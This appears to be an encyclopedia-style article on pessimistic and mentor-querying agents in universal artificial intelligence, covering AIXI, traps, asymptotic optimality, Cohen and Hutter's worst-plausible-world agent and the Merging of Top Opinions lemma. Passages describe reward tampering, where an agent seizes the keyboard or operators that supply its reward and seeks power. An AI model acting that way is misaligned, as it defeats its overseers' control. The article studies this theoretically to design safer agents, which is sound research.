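# Pessimistic and mentor-querying agents in universal artificial intelligence

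## Background: Bayesian agents in worlds where mistakes cannot be undone

Universal artificial intelligence is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies ideal learning agents, which have unlimited computing power and almost no built-in assumptions about the world. Its central example is AIXI, an agent Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI assigns a weight to every hypothesis about the world that a computer program can express, updates the weights as evidence comes in, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Pessimistic and mentor-querying agents are variants of AIXI that act cautiously when they have little evidence and sometimes let a mentor, a trusted human or automatic policy, choose the action.

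This small family of agents includes the boxed agent BoMAI, which dates from 2019. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, defined an agent that plans for the worst world it still considers plausible. A line of cautious imitation learners followed between 2022 and 2025, and Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtained a similar caution by simpler means. All of these agents are mathematical definitions, and most of them are incomputable or need far too much computation to run. They are of interest because of theorems about what such an agent will do over its whole lifetime in a world its designers know very little about. The theorems address the problem that some errors are permanent, which most work on reinforcement learning (learning from a reward signal by trial and error) assumes away.

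### The interaction loop and the agent's hypotheses

Time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the world returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number between 0 and 1. Then the cycle repeats, and nothing ever resets. The history $h_{<t}$ is the full record of actions, observations and rewards before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives a probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ for each action after any history. A world-model $\nu$ is a hypothesis about the other half of the loop: it gives the probability $\nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ of the next observation and reward for any history and action. Together a policy and a world-model fix the probability of every stretch of history:

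$$P^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{\le t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\, \nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k} a_k).$$

Textbook reinforcement learning mostly works with Markov decision processes, where the future depends only on the current state rather than the whole history. The list of states is usually finite, so an agent can meet the same state again and again. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of a world that doesn't fit this model. The world shows the agent nothing and gives no reward unless the latest action is the word "prime" or "composite" and correctly describes the number of the current step. No finite table of states captures that rule. Some simple safety rules stop working in worlds like this. Allowing the agent to do only what the mentor did in the same state is useless if states hardly ever recur.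 Cohen and Hutter point out that where the rules of the world can change, even an exact recurrence would not show that the action is still safe.

The agent starts with a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of world-models (countable means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on) and gives each a prior weight $w(\nu) > 0$, with the weights summing to 1. After a history $h_{<t}$, Bayes' rule turns these into posterior weights:

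$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = \frac{w(\nu) \prod_{k<t} \nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)}{\sum_{\nu' \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu') \prod_{k<t} \nu'(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)}.$$

At each step, the agent multiplies each world-model's weight by the probability that model gave to the latest observation and reward, then divides by the denominator so that the weights sum to 1. If two world-models start with weight 0.5 each, and one gave the latest observation and reward probability 0.9 while the other gave them 0.3, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. These probabilities are conditional on the agent's actions, so the agent learns about the world only from the observations and rewards it receives, not from its own choice of action.

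Bayes' rule only redistributes weight among the hypotheses in the class, so a hypothesis that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight. The theorems in this field therefore assume *prior support*, meaning that the true world $\mu$ is one of the world-models in $\mathcal{M}$. If the agent also forms hypotheses about its mentor, the true mentor policy must likewise be in the class of candidate policies. Cohen and Hutter consider prior support innocuous for the largest class in common use, which contains every semicomputable world-model (roughly, every one whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below). It is a substantive assumption for the smaller classes that any practical approximation would need.

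If the agent's prior gives the true world positive probability, then with probability 1 that world's posterior weight does not fade to zero, and the agent's predictions about the consequences of its own actions converge on the truth. But Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), stresses that the agent learns the value of the actions it takes but may stay wrong forever about those it never takes. The only general way to correct these errors is to take those actions or watch someone else take them.

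### Value, the universal prior and AIXI

The *value* of a policy is the expected sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. For a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\right].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ scales the result back to the reward range, so that a policy earning ½ at every step has value ½. Discounting also gives the agent an effective horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, roughly the next 460 steps carry 99 percent of the weight. Some of the theory allows other discount schedules, with horizons that grow as the agent ages. The sum starts at the present step, so it excludes reward the agent has already forfeited, which matters a lot for how one judges a learner.

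Since the agent does not know $\mu$, it can only average over its hypotheses. The value of a policy in the mixture $\xi$ of all world-models is the posterior-weighted mean of its values in each:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}).$$

A policy that maximizes this quantity is Bayes-optimal. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for one particular kind of prior. The *universal prior* covers all semicomputable world-models and sets

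$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. Each extra bit halves the weight, which is a formal version of Occam's razor. (The weights of the universal prior may sum to less than 1, and so may the probabilities inside a world-model; one can read the missing probability as the chance that the world simply ends. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, treat this as mainly a technical device.) In full, then,

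$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) \quad \text{with} \quad w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

The maximization alternates between selecting the best action and averaging over the percepts that might follow, with a new best action selected for each possible percept, until it reaches the horizon.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound on the Legg-Hutter intelligence score, which is an agent's expected reward across all computable worlds, with simpler worlds weighted more heavily. The main limitation it identifies is that neither AIXI nor the score is computable. Optimality on average over a prior is also weaker than it sounds, because it depends on the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal action.

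AIXI would have another problem even if it learned perfectly. Designers intend the reward $r_t$ to track something, such as how well a task is going, but the agent receives it as a number on an input, and the formula for value does not refer to the task. If the agent can gain control over how that number is produced, for instance by taking over the machine or the people that supply it, then a policy that gains and keeps this control can have a value close to 1 even if the task is never done. This is *reward tampering*, also known as wireheading. Ebtekar and Cohen cite a line of work arguing that we should expect a sufficiently capable reward maximizer to tamper with its reward and to seek power to influence future outcomes. Better learning does not prevent this, because a more accurate picture of the world includes a more accurate picture of where the reward comes from.

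### Why trial and error fails

A *trap* is a state from which the agent can never recover its lost reward. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a minimal example, called HeavenHell. The agent has two buttons, and only its first press affects its reward. In one world, pressing the left button first leads to reward 0 forever, and pressing the right leads to reward 1 forever. In the other world, these outcomes are swapped. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart before it presses a button.

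The usual yardstick for a learner is *regret*, the reward it forfeits by not having followed the best policy from the start. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, define it over the first $T$ steps as

$$R_T(\pi,\mu) = \sup_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

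If learning works, the average regret $R_T / T$ should shrink towards zero. Let $p$ be the probability that a learner presses left. Its regret is $pT$ in the world where left is the trap and $(1-p)T$ in the mirror world. These add up to $T$, so in at least one of the two worlds the average regret is ½ or more, however large $T$ becomes. The agent finds out which side is the trap only after it has chosen, so more computing power would not help, and neither would a cleverer prior unless it happened to contain the answer.

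Most of the literature avoids the example by assumption. In an *ergodic* environment, every state is reachable from every other, so an agent can always recover from a mistake. Leike and colleagues use a milder condition called recoverability. Under this condition, if an agent follows the worst possible policy up to step $t$ and then switches to the best one, its loss compared with having acted optimally all along shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. Given recoverability and a well-behaved discount schedule, they prove that regret grows more slowly than time. The condition is sensible for a video game that restarts, but Cohen and colleagues argue that it is the wrong preparation for a dangerous world. They compare it with the assumption of Gaussian noise in statistics. A method that assumes Gaussian noise usually does only a little worse on real noise, they argue, whereas one that assumes every mistake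 is reversible may fail catastrophically because it does not account for irreversible mistakes.

One could also judge an agent by how well it acts from its current situation onward. Hutter suggested that it is unfair to blame the two-button agent for a lifetime of lost reward when it made only one wrong decision, with too little information.

### The price of guaranteed optimality

That idea has a precise form. Write $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ for the highest value that any policy can reach in world $\nu$ from history $h_{<t}$ onwards. Hutter and Tor Lattimore, in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), call a policy $\pi$ *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every world of the class,

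$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability } 1,$$

and *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first $t$ steps goes to zero. The weak version lets the agent make infinitely many bad mistakes as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time. Both are asymptotic guarantees, statements about the limit of infinite time that give no date by which they hold.

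Both are also forgiving about traps, because the comparison starts from the agent's actual history. An agent that has fallen into a trap is compared only with policies in the same trap. The two-button agent that presses the wrong button is optimal from the next step on, since every policy now earns zero. For this reason *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper that accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, advises treating the notion with some skepticism.

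Asymptotic optimality in every computable world can be harmful. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns any agent with this property, and needs a few definitions. An *event* is any set of infinite histories to which one can assign a probability. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if some computable routine, run for $k$ steps from a recognizable kind of situation that keeps recurring, would bring the event about with probability at least $\varepsilon$, for some fixed $k$ and $\varepsilon > 0$. Otherwise, the event has *become inaccessible*. This is a strong condition, because after some time the agent never again gets a recognizable opportunity with even a fixed small chance of causing the event.

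*Destruction* is then an event that the authors deliberately leave unspecified. A reader may take it to mean that all future rewards are 0, that the agent's actions no longer affect its observations and rewards, or that a sensible human judge who read the history would say the agent had been destroyed. An agent is *incapacitated* if its own destruction has become inaccessible. The term fits because an agent acting in the physical world that cannot find any way to destroy itself has lost most ordinary abilities, though the same would not follow for a program that only plays chess. The authors illustrate this by noting that mental hospitals have to think about who gets a pen.

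The theorem needs only one assumption about the true world, called *No Heaven*, which is that the agent's value does not approach 1. Formally, $\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \neq 1$ with probability 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as such rewards do not come to fill nearly all of its effective horizon. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point where it is inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Nearly the same result holds for weakly optimal agents, with "keeps recurring" tightened to "recurs in a positive share of all steps".

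For the proof, suppose that the agent, in some recurring kind of situation, runs a certain routine exactly $n-1$ times and then never again. Consider a second world that matches the true one until the agent has completed the routine for the $n$th time, and then pays reward 1 for ever. This second world is computable, so the guarantee applies to it. The agent never completes the routine an $n$th time, so its experience has the same probabilities in both worlds, and by No Heaven its value stays short of 1 in both. Yet in the second world, whenever the agent is one action away from finishing the routine, it could get a value of 1 by taking that action. If this happens infinitely often, the gap between the agent's value and the best value never shrinks to zero, which contradicts the guarantee. An induction on the length of the routine, starting with one-step routines, shows that it does happen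 infinitely often. So the agent runs every computable routine infinitely often from every recurring situation. This result is called the Try Everything Lemma.

If destruction stays accessible, one of those routines has at least an $\varepsilon$ chance of causing destruction on each run, so the chance of surviving $N$ separate runs is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent, this bound is about 4 in 100,000 after a thousand runs, and it approaches zero as the number of runs grows.

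The argument holds even if a Bayesian agent gives the imagined heaven a prior weight of one in a trillion, because the guarantee covers all computable worlds, including very improbable ones. One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would make him fly. He thought it improbable and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous for the rest of his life. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle the question.

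How much should one read into this? The conclusion is an either/or, and in a world where destruction was never accessible in the first place it holds trivially. It also gives no date, so a particular agent might do useful work for a very long time before its luck runs out. And anyone willing to exclude the heaven worlds in advance escapes the argument, at the price of a guarantee that no longer covers every computable world. In another direction the theorem is broader than its title. It holds for *any* event, so one may substitute some irreversible harm to other people for the destruction of the agent, and the agent will either cause it or lose the means to. The known asymptotically optimal agents offer no way round. Cohen and colleagues discuss three: Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws a world-model from the posterior and acts as if it were true for a while; BayesExp, which explores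 in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough; and Inq, whose chance of exploring rises with the information it expects to gain. All three obey the Try Everything Lemma whether or not No Heaven holds. (The paper lists Thompson sampling as weakly optimal. Leike and colleagues had proved a related property, convergence of the expected gap to zero, and left the weak version open.)

### The opposite failure

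AIXI avoids this fate because it is not asymptotically optimal. It explores only when exploring seems worthwhile, and it may eventually stop for good. Laurent Orseau, who proved that no Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, called this the "good enough effect".

Cohen and colleagues work through a case with numbers. Action 0 always pays ½. Action 1 pays nothing before some unknown step $i$ and pays 1 from then on, and it may be that the step never comes. The agent gives "never" a prior weight of ½ and gives each finite $i$ a weight of $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$, so that $i=0$ gets ¼. The discount factor is 0.9. At the very start, a single trial of action 1 is a good buy. With probability ¼ it reveals a lifetime of full reward, and otherwise it costs one step's pay, for a value of

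$$0.25 \cdot 1 + 0.75 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

against 0.5 for never trying. Suppose, though, that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every $i$ up to 100, and the weight of "never" rises to 102/103. One more trial is now worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than the 0.5 on offer for staying put. The agent takes action 0 from then on. If action 1 in fact starts to pay at step 200, the agent forgoes half of the available reward for the rest of time and never finds out.

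The general proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* has the same structure. It uses a world in which exploring forfeits nearly a whole effective horizon of reward. If a Bayes-optimal agent kept exploring there, it would learn that its own policy earned little, but its weight on the true world would imply that a value of ½ was available. This is a contradiction, so the agent must stop exploring at some step. In a second world that is identical up to that step but then rewards the abandoned action, the agent falls exactly ½ short of the optimal value from then on.

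Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for an agent to stop exploring early, given what happens to agents that never stop, but stopping early does not make an agent cautious. AIXI maximizes expected reward, which treats a permanent loss like any other loss. Offered a choice between a certain reward of ½ for ever and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of reward 1 for ever and a 10 percent chance of a trap, it takes the gamble, since 0.9 is more than 0.5. Ebtekar and Cohen write that AIXI's prior directs its exploration and also determines whether it avoids traps or steers into them. A Bayes-optimal agent can therefore miss a great opportunity because it explores too little, and still end up in a trap because it takes a bet that looked favourable.

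### What a mentor supplies

In the two-button example, the problem disappears if a mentor who knows which button is safe can press it for the agent. The agent is no cleverer than before, but the mentor supplies information that the agent could not have obtained by reasoning. Ebtekar and Cohen state the general point that an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own in fully general environments.

A mentor provides exploration for the agent. The agent's forecasts converge on the truth only for behavior that someone actually carries out. When the mentor acts, the agent sees the results and learns the value of acting that way, without having to devise risky experiments of its own. The mentor does not have to be especially good for this to work, which is why Cohen and colleagues avoid the word "expert". Cohen and Hutter assume nothing about the mentor except prior support.

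A mediocre mentor suffices because the standard changes along with the method. In place of the best possible value $V^{*}_{\mu}$, the agent has to reach at least the value of the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ in the limit:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\; V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^m}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \ge 0 \quad \text{with probability } 1.$$

This standard no longer forces the agent to try everything. A heaven hidden behind some bizarre routine still raises $V^{*}_{\mu}$, but if the mentor would never perform the routine, it adds nothing to $V^{\pi^m}_{\mu}$, and the agent need not look for it. The agent can still outperform its mentor, because it keeps maximizing reward using what it has learned. An agent that always deferred would meet the standard trivially, but it could never surpass the mentor and would use up all of the mentor's time. Cohen and colleagues proved a more interesting result for an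 agent they call Mentee, which matches the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

The mentor does need to be trustworthy with respect to the harm in question, so the mentor should be a pilot if the task is flying and a surgeon if it is surgery. A mentor who knows some safe thing to do can be safe without being able to recognize danger, because many disastrous sequences of actions are so complicated or unfamiliar that a person would never stumble into them. That person might also fail to spot them in someone else's plan, which is a problem for designs that rely on a human overseer to veto dangerous actions.

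The protection covers only exploration. Whenever the agent does not ask the mentor, it acts on its own estimate of what is best, and that estimate may be badly wrong in situations unlike any it has met. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalization could still lead their agent to destruction when it is only doing what it expects to bring reward.

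## Acting on the worst plausible world-model

Cohen and Hutter change how the agent estimates a policy's value, to address the danger of bad estimates in unfamiliar situations. AIXI rates a policy by its average value over all world-models. Their pessimistic agent sets aside the least probable world-models and rates a policy by its value in the worst of those that remain.

### The plausible set and the max-min policy

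At each step the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight. Starting from the top, it adds them to a set until their total weight exceeds the pessimism level $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The result is the *plausible set* $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$, the smallest set of top-weighted world-models for which

$$\sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) > \beta.$$

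Cohen and Hutter call an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ "95% pessimistic". The plausible set is finite even if the agent started with infinitely many hypotheses, because the weights sum to 1, so finitely many of them are enough to exceed any $\beta$ below 1.

The *worst-case value* of a policy is the lowest value that any world-model in the plausible set gives it. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value:

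$$\pi^{\beta}_t \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}).$$

It takes only the first action of that policy. At the next step, it updates the weights, rebuilds the plausible set and plans again.

The agent first fixes a policy, then looks for the world-model in which that policy does worst. Two policies may therefore be scored under different world-models, which would not happen if the agent chose one pessimistic world-model and planned for it. In an informal post about the design, Michael Cohen imagines approximating this worst case with an adversary that takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that explains past observations well but makes the plan look bad.

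### A road and a shortcut

Suppose the agent has three world-models left and two options, a road it knows and a shortcut it has never tried.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of the road | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent averages. The shortcut is worth

$$0.80 \cdot 0.9 + 0.15 \cdot 0.8 + 0.05 \cdot 0 = 0.84,$$

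which beats 0.6, so the agent takes it.

A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.90$ starts its plausible set with A. The total of 0.80 is below $\beta$, so the agent adds B to reach 0.95 and stops. The shortcut's lowest value in A and B is 0.8, so this agent takes it too. With $\beta = 0.96$, a total of 0.95 is not enough, so the agent also adds C. The shortcut's lowest value is now 0 and the road's is still 0.6, so the agent takes the road.

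C has no influence while $\beta$ is below 0.95, but from 0.95 upwards it abruptly begins to determine the pessimistic agent's choice. Once a world-model is in the plausible set, its weight no longer matters. By comparison, the Bayesian agent would reject the shortcut only if C's weight exceeded about 32 percent, with A and B sharing the rest in the same proportion as before. Below $\beta = 0.80$ the set contains only A, so the pessimistic agent acts on its most probable hypothesis.

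A world-model with posterior weight $w$ is certain to be in the plausible set if $\beta$ is at least $1 - w$. An agent that must take account of a one-in-a-million hypothesis may therefore need $\beta = 0.999999$, and it may then also have to admit a great many other hypotheses, each predicting different ways a plan could go badly. As a rule of thumb, Cohen and Hutter suggest that a 99% pessimistic agent should act on any pattern it can be more than 99% sure of. Its usefulness then depends on how often people miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. Cohen and Hutter hesitantly answer "very often", so they expect the agent to outperform some human mentors. In the informal post, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level where one could be confident of its safety.

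### Doubt about the world, not bad luck

The pessimistic agent takes the minimum over world-models, but within each one it still computes an ordinary expected value. In the earlier choice between a certain ½ and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of a trap, if every plausible world-model gives those odds, the gamble has a worst-case value of 0.9 and the agent takes it, just as AIXI does. It declines only if some plausible world-model gives a chance of winning below one half. The agent is pessimistic about which world-model is true, and this gives no protection against a risk that it understands and considers worth taking.

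Cohen and Hutter cite a 1994 method by Matthias Heger that is pessimistic about chance outcomes. It maximizes the worst possible return in a Markov decision process whose rules are known. Chris Gaskett tested such extreme pessimism in 2003 and found it did more harm than good. Two papers from 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, are closer to Cohen and Hutter's approach. Their methods plan for the worst transition probabilities within some margin of error. But that margin has to hold for every state, so somebody must already have visited the failure states that the plan is supposed to avoid. Cohen and Hutter's plausible set doesn't require those visits, since its weights come from whatever history the agent has.

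The definition above uses a single world-model for the whole future, but the approximation algorithm in Cohen and Hutter's appendix takes a new minimum over world-models at every step. Suppose a two-step plan gives rewards of 1 and then 0 in one plausible world-model, and 0 and then 1 in another. Under the definition, the plan's worst-case total is 1, ignoring discounting. The algorithm can combine the bad first step of one world-model with the bad second step of the other, which gives the plan a score of 0. The algorithm is therefore more pessimistic than the policy it approximates, and the theorems are about the policy.

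### Why the agent avoids the untried

Suppose A, B and C make identical predictions about everything that happens on the road. The agent could then drive the road a thousand times without learning anything about the shortcut. Bayes' rule multiplies all three weights by the same factors, so after normalization they are still 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. With $\beta = 0.96$, the agent stays on the road.

Suppose the mentor takes the shortcut once and earns a good reward. C gave this outcome probability zero, so its weight falls to zero. If A and B predicted the outcome equally well, their weights become about 0.84 and 0.16. The plausible set contains both, the shortcut scores 0.8, and the agent will now take it. The agent had avoided the shortcut because it lacked evidence. Highly variable but well-documented results would not have deterred it in the same way.

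The same thing happens with almost any act that nobody has yet performed. A rich class of hypotheses contains a world-model that matches the true world up to the moment of the act and gives zero reward from then on. Because the two have made the same predictions so far, past data cannot change the ratio of their weights. The class also contains a world-model in which the act leads to paradise, but that model does not affect the minimum. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the zero-reward model in the plausible set, the agent will leave the first attempt to its mentor, and Cohen and Hutter use this to prove a bound on the probability of unprecedented events. Ebtekar and Cohen relate this kind of novelty to what economists call Knightian uncertainty, which is ignorance about situations for which one has no learned model, as opposed to risk with known odds.

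Cohen and Hutter apply the idea informally to reward tampering. Suppose that people in Oxford judge the agent's work and type its reward on a keyboard. One world-model equates reward with the number typed, and another equates it with how satisfied the operators are. As long as the operators type what they think, the two models fit the data equally well. They differ only in what they predict would happen if the agent seized the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might find it worthwhile to seize the keyboard to learn which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its plausible set would assign this action a value no higher than its value under the satisfaction model, which is presumably very low.

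The argument is attractive, but it relies on a hypothesis that is strictly speaking false, since the number typed determines the reward. The satisfaction model keeps its weight only while the number typed matches the satisfaction, and each typing error is some evidence against it. Cohen and Hutter offer the example as motivation and do not claim that it settles the matter. They advise readers to take the worrying half of the argument more seriously than the reassuring half.

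### The optimistic agent

The max-min rule is an inversion of an earlier design. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that keeps a finite set $\mathcal{M}_t$ of hypotheses and follows

$$\pi^{\circ}_t \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}).$$

An optimistic agent rates each policy by the world-model, from an arbitrary finite set, in which that policy does best. Cohen and Hutter replaced this maximum over world-models with a minimum, and the arbitrary set with the set of plausible world-models. They describe optimism as a way to encourage exploration and pessimism as a way to discourage novelty.

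*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) shows most clearly why optimism works as a way of learning, using a finite class of deterministic worlds that includes the true one. The agent picks the world-model with the highest attainable value among those that fit the history, and follows the best policy for it. If an observation contradicts this world-model, the agent discards it and picks again, which can happen only finitely often. Eventually the agent holds a world-model that its experience never contradicts, and from then on it receives exactly the rewards that the world-model predicts. These are at least as good as the best attainable in the true world, because the true world was also among the candidates. So the agent acts optimally from some point on, even if its final hypothesis is false. The number of mistakes it makes is also bounded. With $\gamma =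 0.99$, each contradicted world-model accounts for at most about 460 steps at which the agent's value is more than 1 percent of the reward range below the best.

An optimistic agent corrects its errors by acting on them, whereas a pessimistic agent's errors can last forever. Sunehag and Hutter give an example with six positions in a row. The agent starts at the left end, where it earns 0 per step. Each of the four middle positions gives −1 per step, and the right end gives either +1 or −1 per step, depending on which of two world-models is true. Suppose the two models have equal weight, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent considers walking to the right end, then staying if the reward there is +1 and returning if it isn't. This plan is worth about 0.31 in the good world and −0.61 in the bad one, for an average of −0.15, while staying at the left end is worth 0. The optimist goes, but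 a Bayesian agent stays put, as does a pessimist with both world-models in its plausible set. If the discount factor is 0.95, the average rises to 0.13 and the Bayesian agent goes too. The pessimist stays put whatever the discount factor, so it never finds out if the right end does give +1.

Sunehag and Hutter use bets to examine whether it is irrational to plan with a maximum or a minimum instead of an average. An agent that satisfies the strictest of their axioms accepts or rejects bets by their expected gain under a single probability distribution. Under weaker axioms, the agent may have a set of distributions. An optimist then accepts a bet if its expected gain is positive under at least one of them, and a pessimist accepts only if it is positive under all of them. If the distributions put the chance of rain anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, an optimist will take either side of an even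 bet on rain and a pessimist will take neither. Economists had developed the pessimistic version, and Sunehag and Hutter consider caution natural for someone who merely predicts. They argue for optimism because an agent that learns by acting has to take risks to gain experience. Cohen and Hutter avoid this objection to pessimism by having the mentor supply the experience.

Optimism is dangerous where there are traps. In the two-button example, each button leads to full reward in one of the two worlds, so the optimist will press either one. The pessimist gives both buttons a score of 0, and Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor whenever every policy scores 0. This depends on the definition considering only policies that never randomize. A coin toss between the buttons has value ½ in both worlds, so an agent allowed to randomize would toss the coin instead of asking. Sunehag and Hutter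 mention an agent that combines the two attitudes by first ruling out every action that leads to disaster in some world of its class and then choosing optimistically among the rest. In the two-button example, this would rule out both buttons.

### The Merging of Top Opinions lemma

An agent that plans for the worst plausible world-model could stay timid for ever, even about its own daily routine, if some plausible world-model kept predicting disaster there. Cohen and Hutter prove that this does not happen. Their central lemma is about predicting sequences, with no actions involved. Let $P$ be the true probability distribution over infinite sequences of symbols, and $Q$ some hypothesis about it. After the symbols $x_{<t}$, the *total variation distance* between them is

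$$d(P, Q \mid x_{<t}) = \sup_{E}\, \bigl|P(E \mid x_{<t}) - Q(E \mid x_{<t})\bigr|,$$

the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event $E$, including events that take the entire future to decide. The *Merging of Top Opinions* lemma states that if the true distribution has positive prior weight, then for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty}\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} d(P, Q \mid x_{<t}) = 0 \quad \text{with probability } 1.$$

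Even the worst predictor in the plausible set becomes accurate in the end.

The lemma follows a line of results that began with a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) contrasts their theorem, which covers predictions about the infinite future, with a weaker notion of merging that covers only the next observation. Closeness in the stronger sense directly limits how much values can differ. If two distributions over the future are within 0.01 in total variation, the expected discounted rewards under them differ by at most 0.01.

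The proof starts from a result in Hutter's *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009). For any hypothesis, with probability 1, either its weight relative to the truth falls to zero or its predictions merge with the truth. This holds even if the agent never identifies the true hypothesis. In one of Hutter's examples, a coin has a fixed bias, while under a rival hypothesis the bias drifts towards the same value. It may never be possible to tell from the data which is right, but their forecasts converge.

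With finitely many hypotheses, this nearly finishes the proof, because those whose weight goes to zero drop out of the plausible set and the rest merge with the truth. With infinitely many, 10 percent of the posterior weight might sit on hypothesis 1,000 at step 1,000, on hypothesis 1,001 at the next step, and so on. Each hypothesis would eventually lose its weight, but the plausible set could always contain a new one with bad predictions. Cohen and Hutter exclude this by proving that the limits of all the individual weights sum to 1, so no share of the weight can keep moving down the list forever. For hypotheses with a joint prior weight of $\delta$ to regain a share $\varepsilon$ of the posterior again and again, they would have to repeatedly assign the observations at least $\varepsilon\, w(P)/\delta$ times the probability that the truth assigns, which happens with probability at most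 $\delta / (\varepsilon\, w(P))$. If the truth has a prior weight of 1 percent, a tail of hypotheses with a joint prior weight of one in a million has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeatedly regaining 10 percent. This chance shrinks to zero for tails that start further down the list. The plausible set therefore eventually draws only on a fixed, finite collection of hypotheses that all merge with the truth.

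The lemma's guarantee is asymptotic, with no bound on how long it takes to hold. Hutter illustrates this with one hypothesis that predicts ones forever and another that predicts $n$ ones followed by zeros forever. The two can't be told apart during the first $n$ steps, and $n$ can be arbitrarily large.

For an agent, the sequence consists of actions, observations and rewards, and its probabilities depend on who chooses the actions. The lemma applies to the behavior that actually occurs, including the steps where the mentor acts. In the limit, every plausible world-model gives the right probabilities for what will happen if the agent and mentor carry on as they do, so the agent's worst-case estimate of the value of that behavior approaches the true value.

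This extends a little beyond the routine. Suppose the agent's actual behavior gives every action at least a tenth of the probability that some other policy would give it. An error in a plausible world-model's predictions about five steps of that other policy then shows up in its predictions about the actual behavior, reduced by a factor of at most $10^5$. Because this bound is fixed, if the error in predicting the actual behavior vanishes, the error about the other policy must vanish too. The argument does not apply if the agent and mentor never take an action that the other policy requires. Hutter gave a similar warning about his own result. The estimated value of a fixed policy converges to the truth, but it is often a bad idea to follow whichever policy has the highest estimate, because that policy does not explore properly.

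In the road example, A, B and C agree about the road, so the distance between them along the agent's actual path is zero from the first step and the lemma holds trivially. Their values for the shortcut still range from 0 to 0.9. If the shortcut is worth 0.9, an agent with $\beta = 0.96$ will take the inferior road forever unless its mentor shows it that the shortcut is better. As long as the true world-model is in the plausible set, the worst-case value of any policy, tried or untried, is no higher than its true value, so the agent may underrate the shortcut but cannot overrate it. If C is true and $\beta = 0.90$, the plausible set excludes C, so the agent gives the shortcut a score of 0.8, takes it, and gets nothing.

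## The guarantee that the agent breaks no precedent before the mentor does

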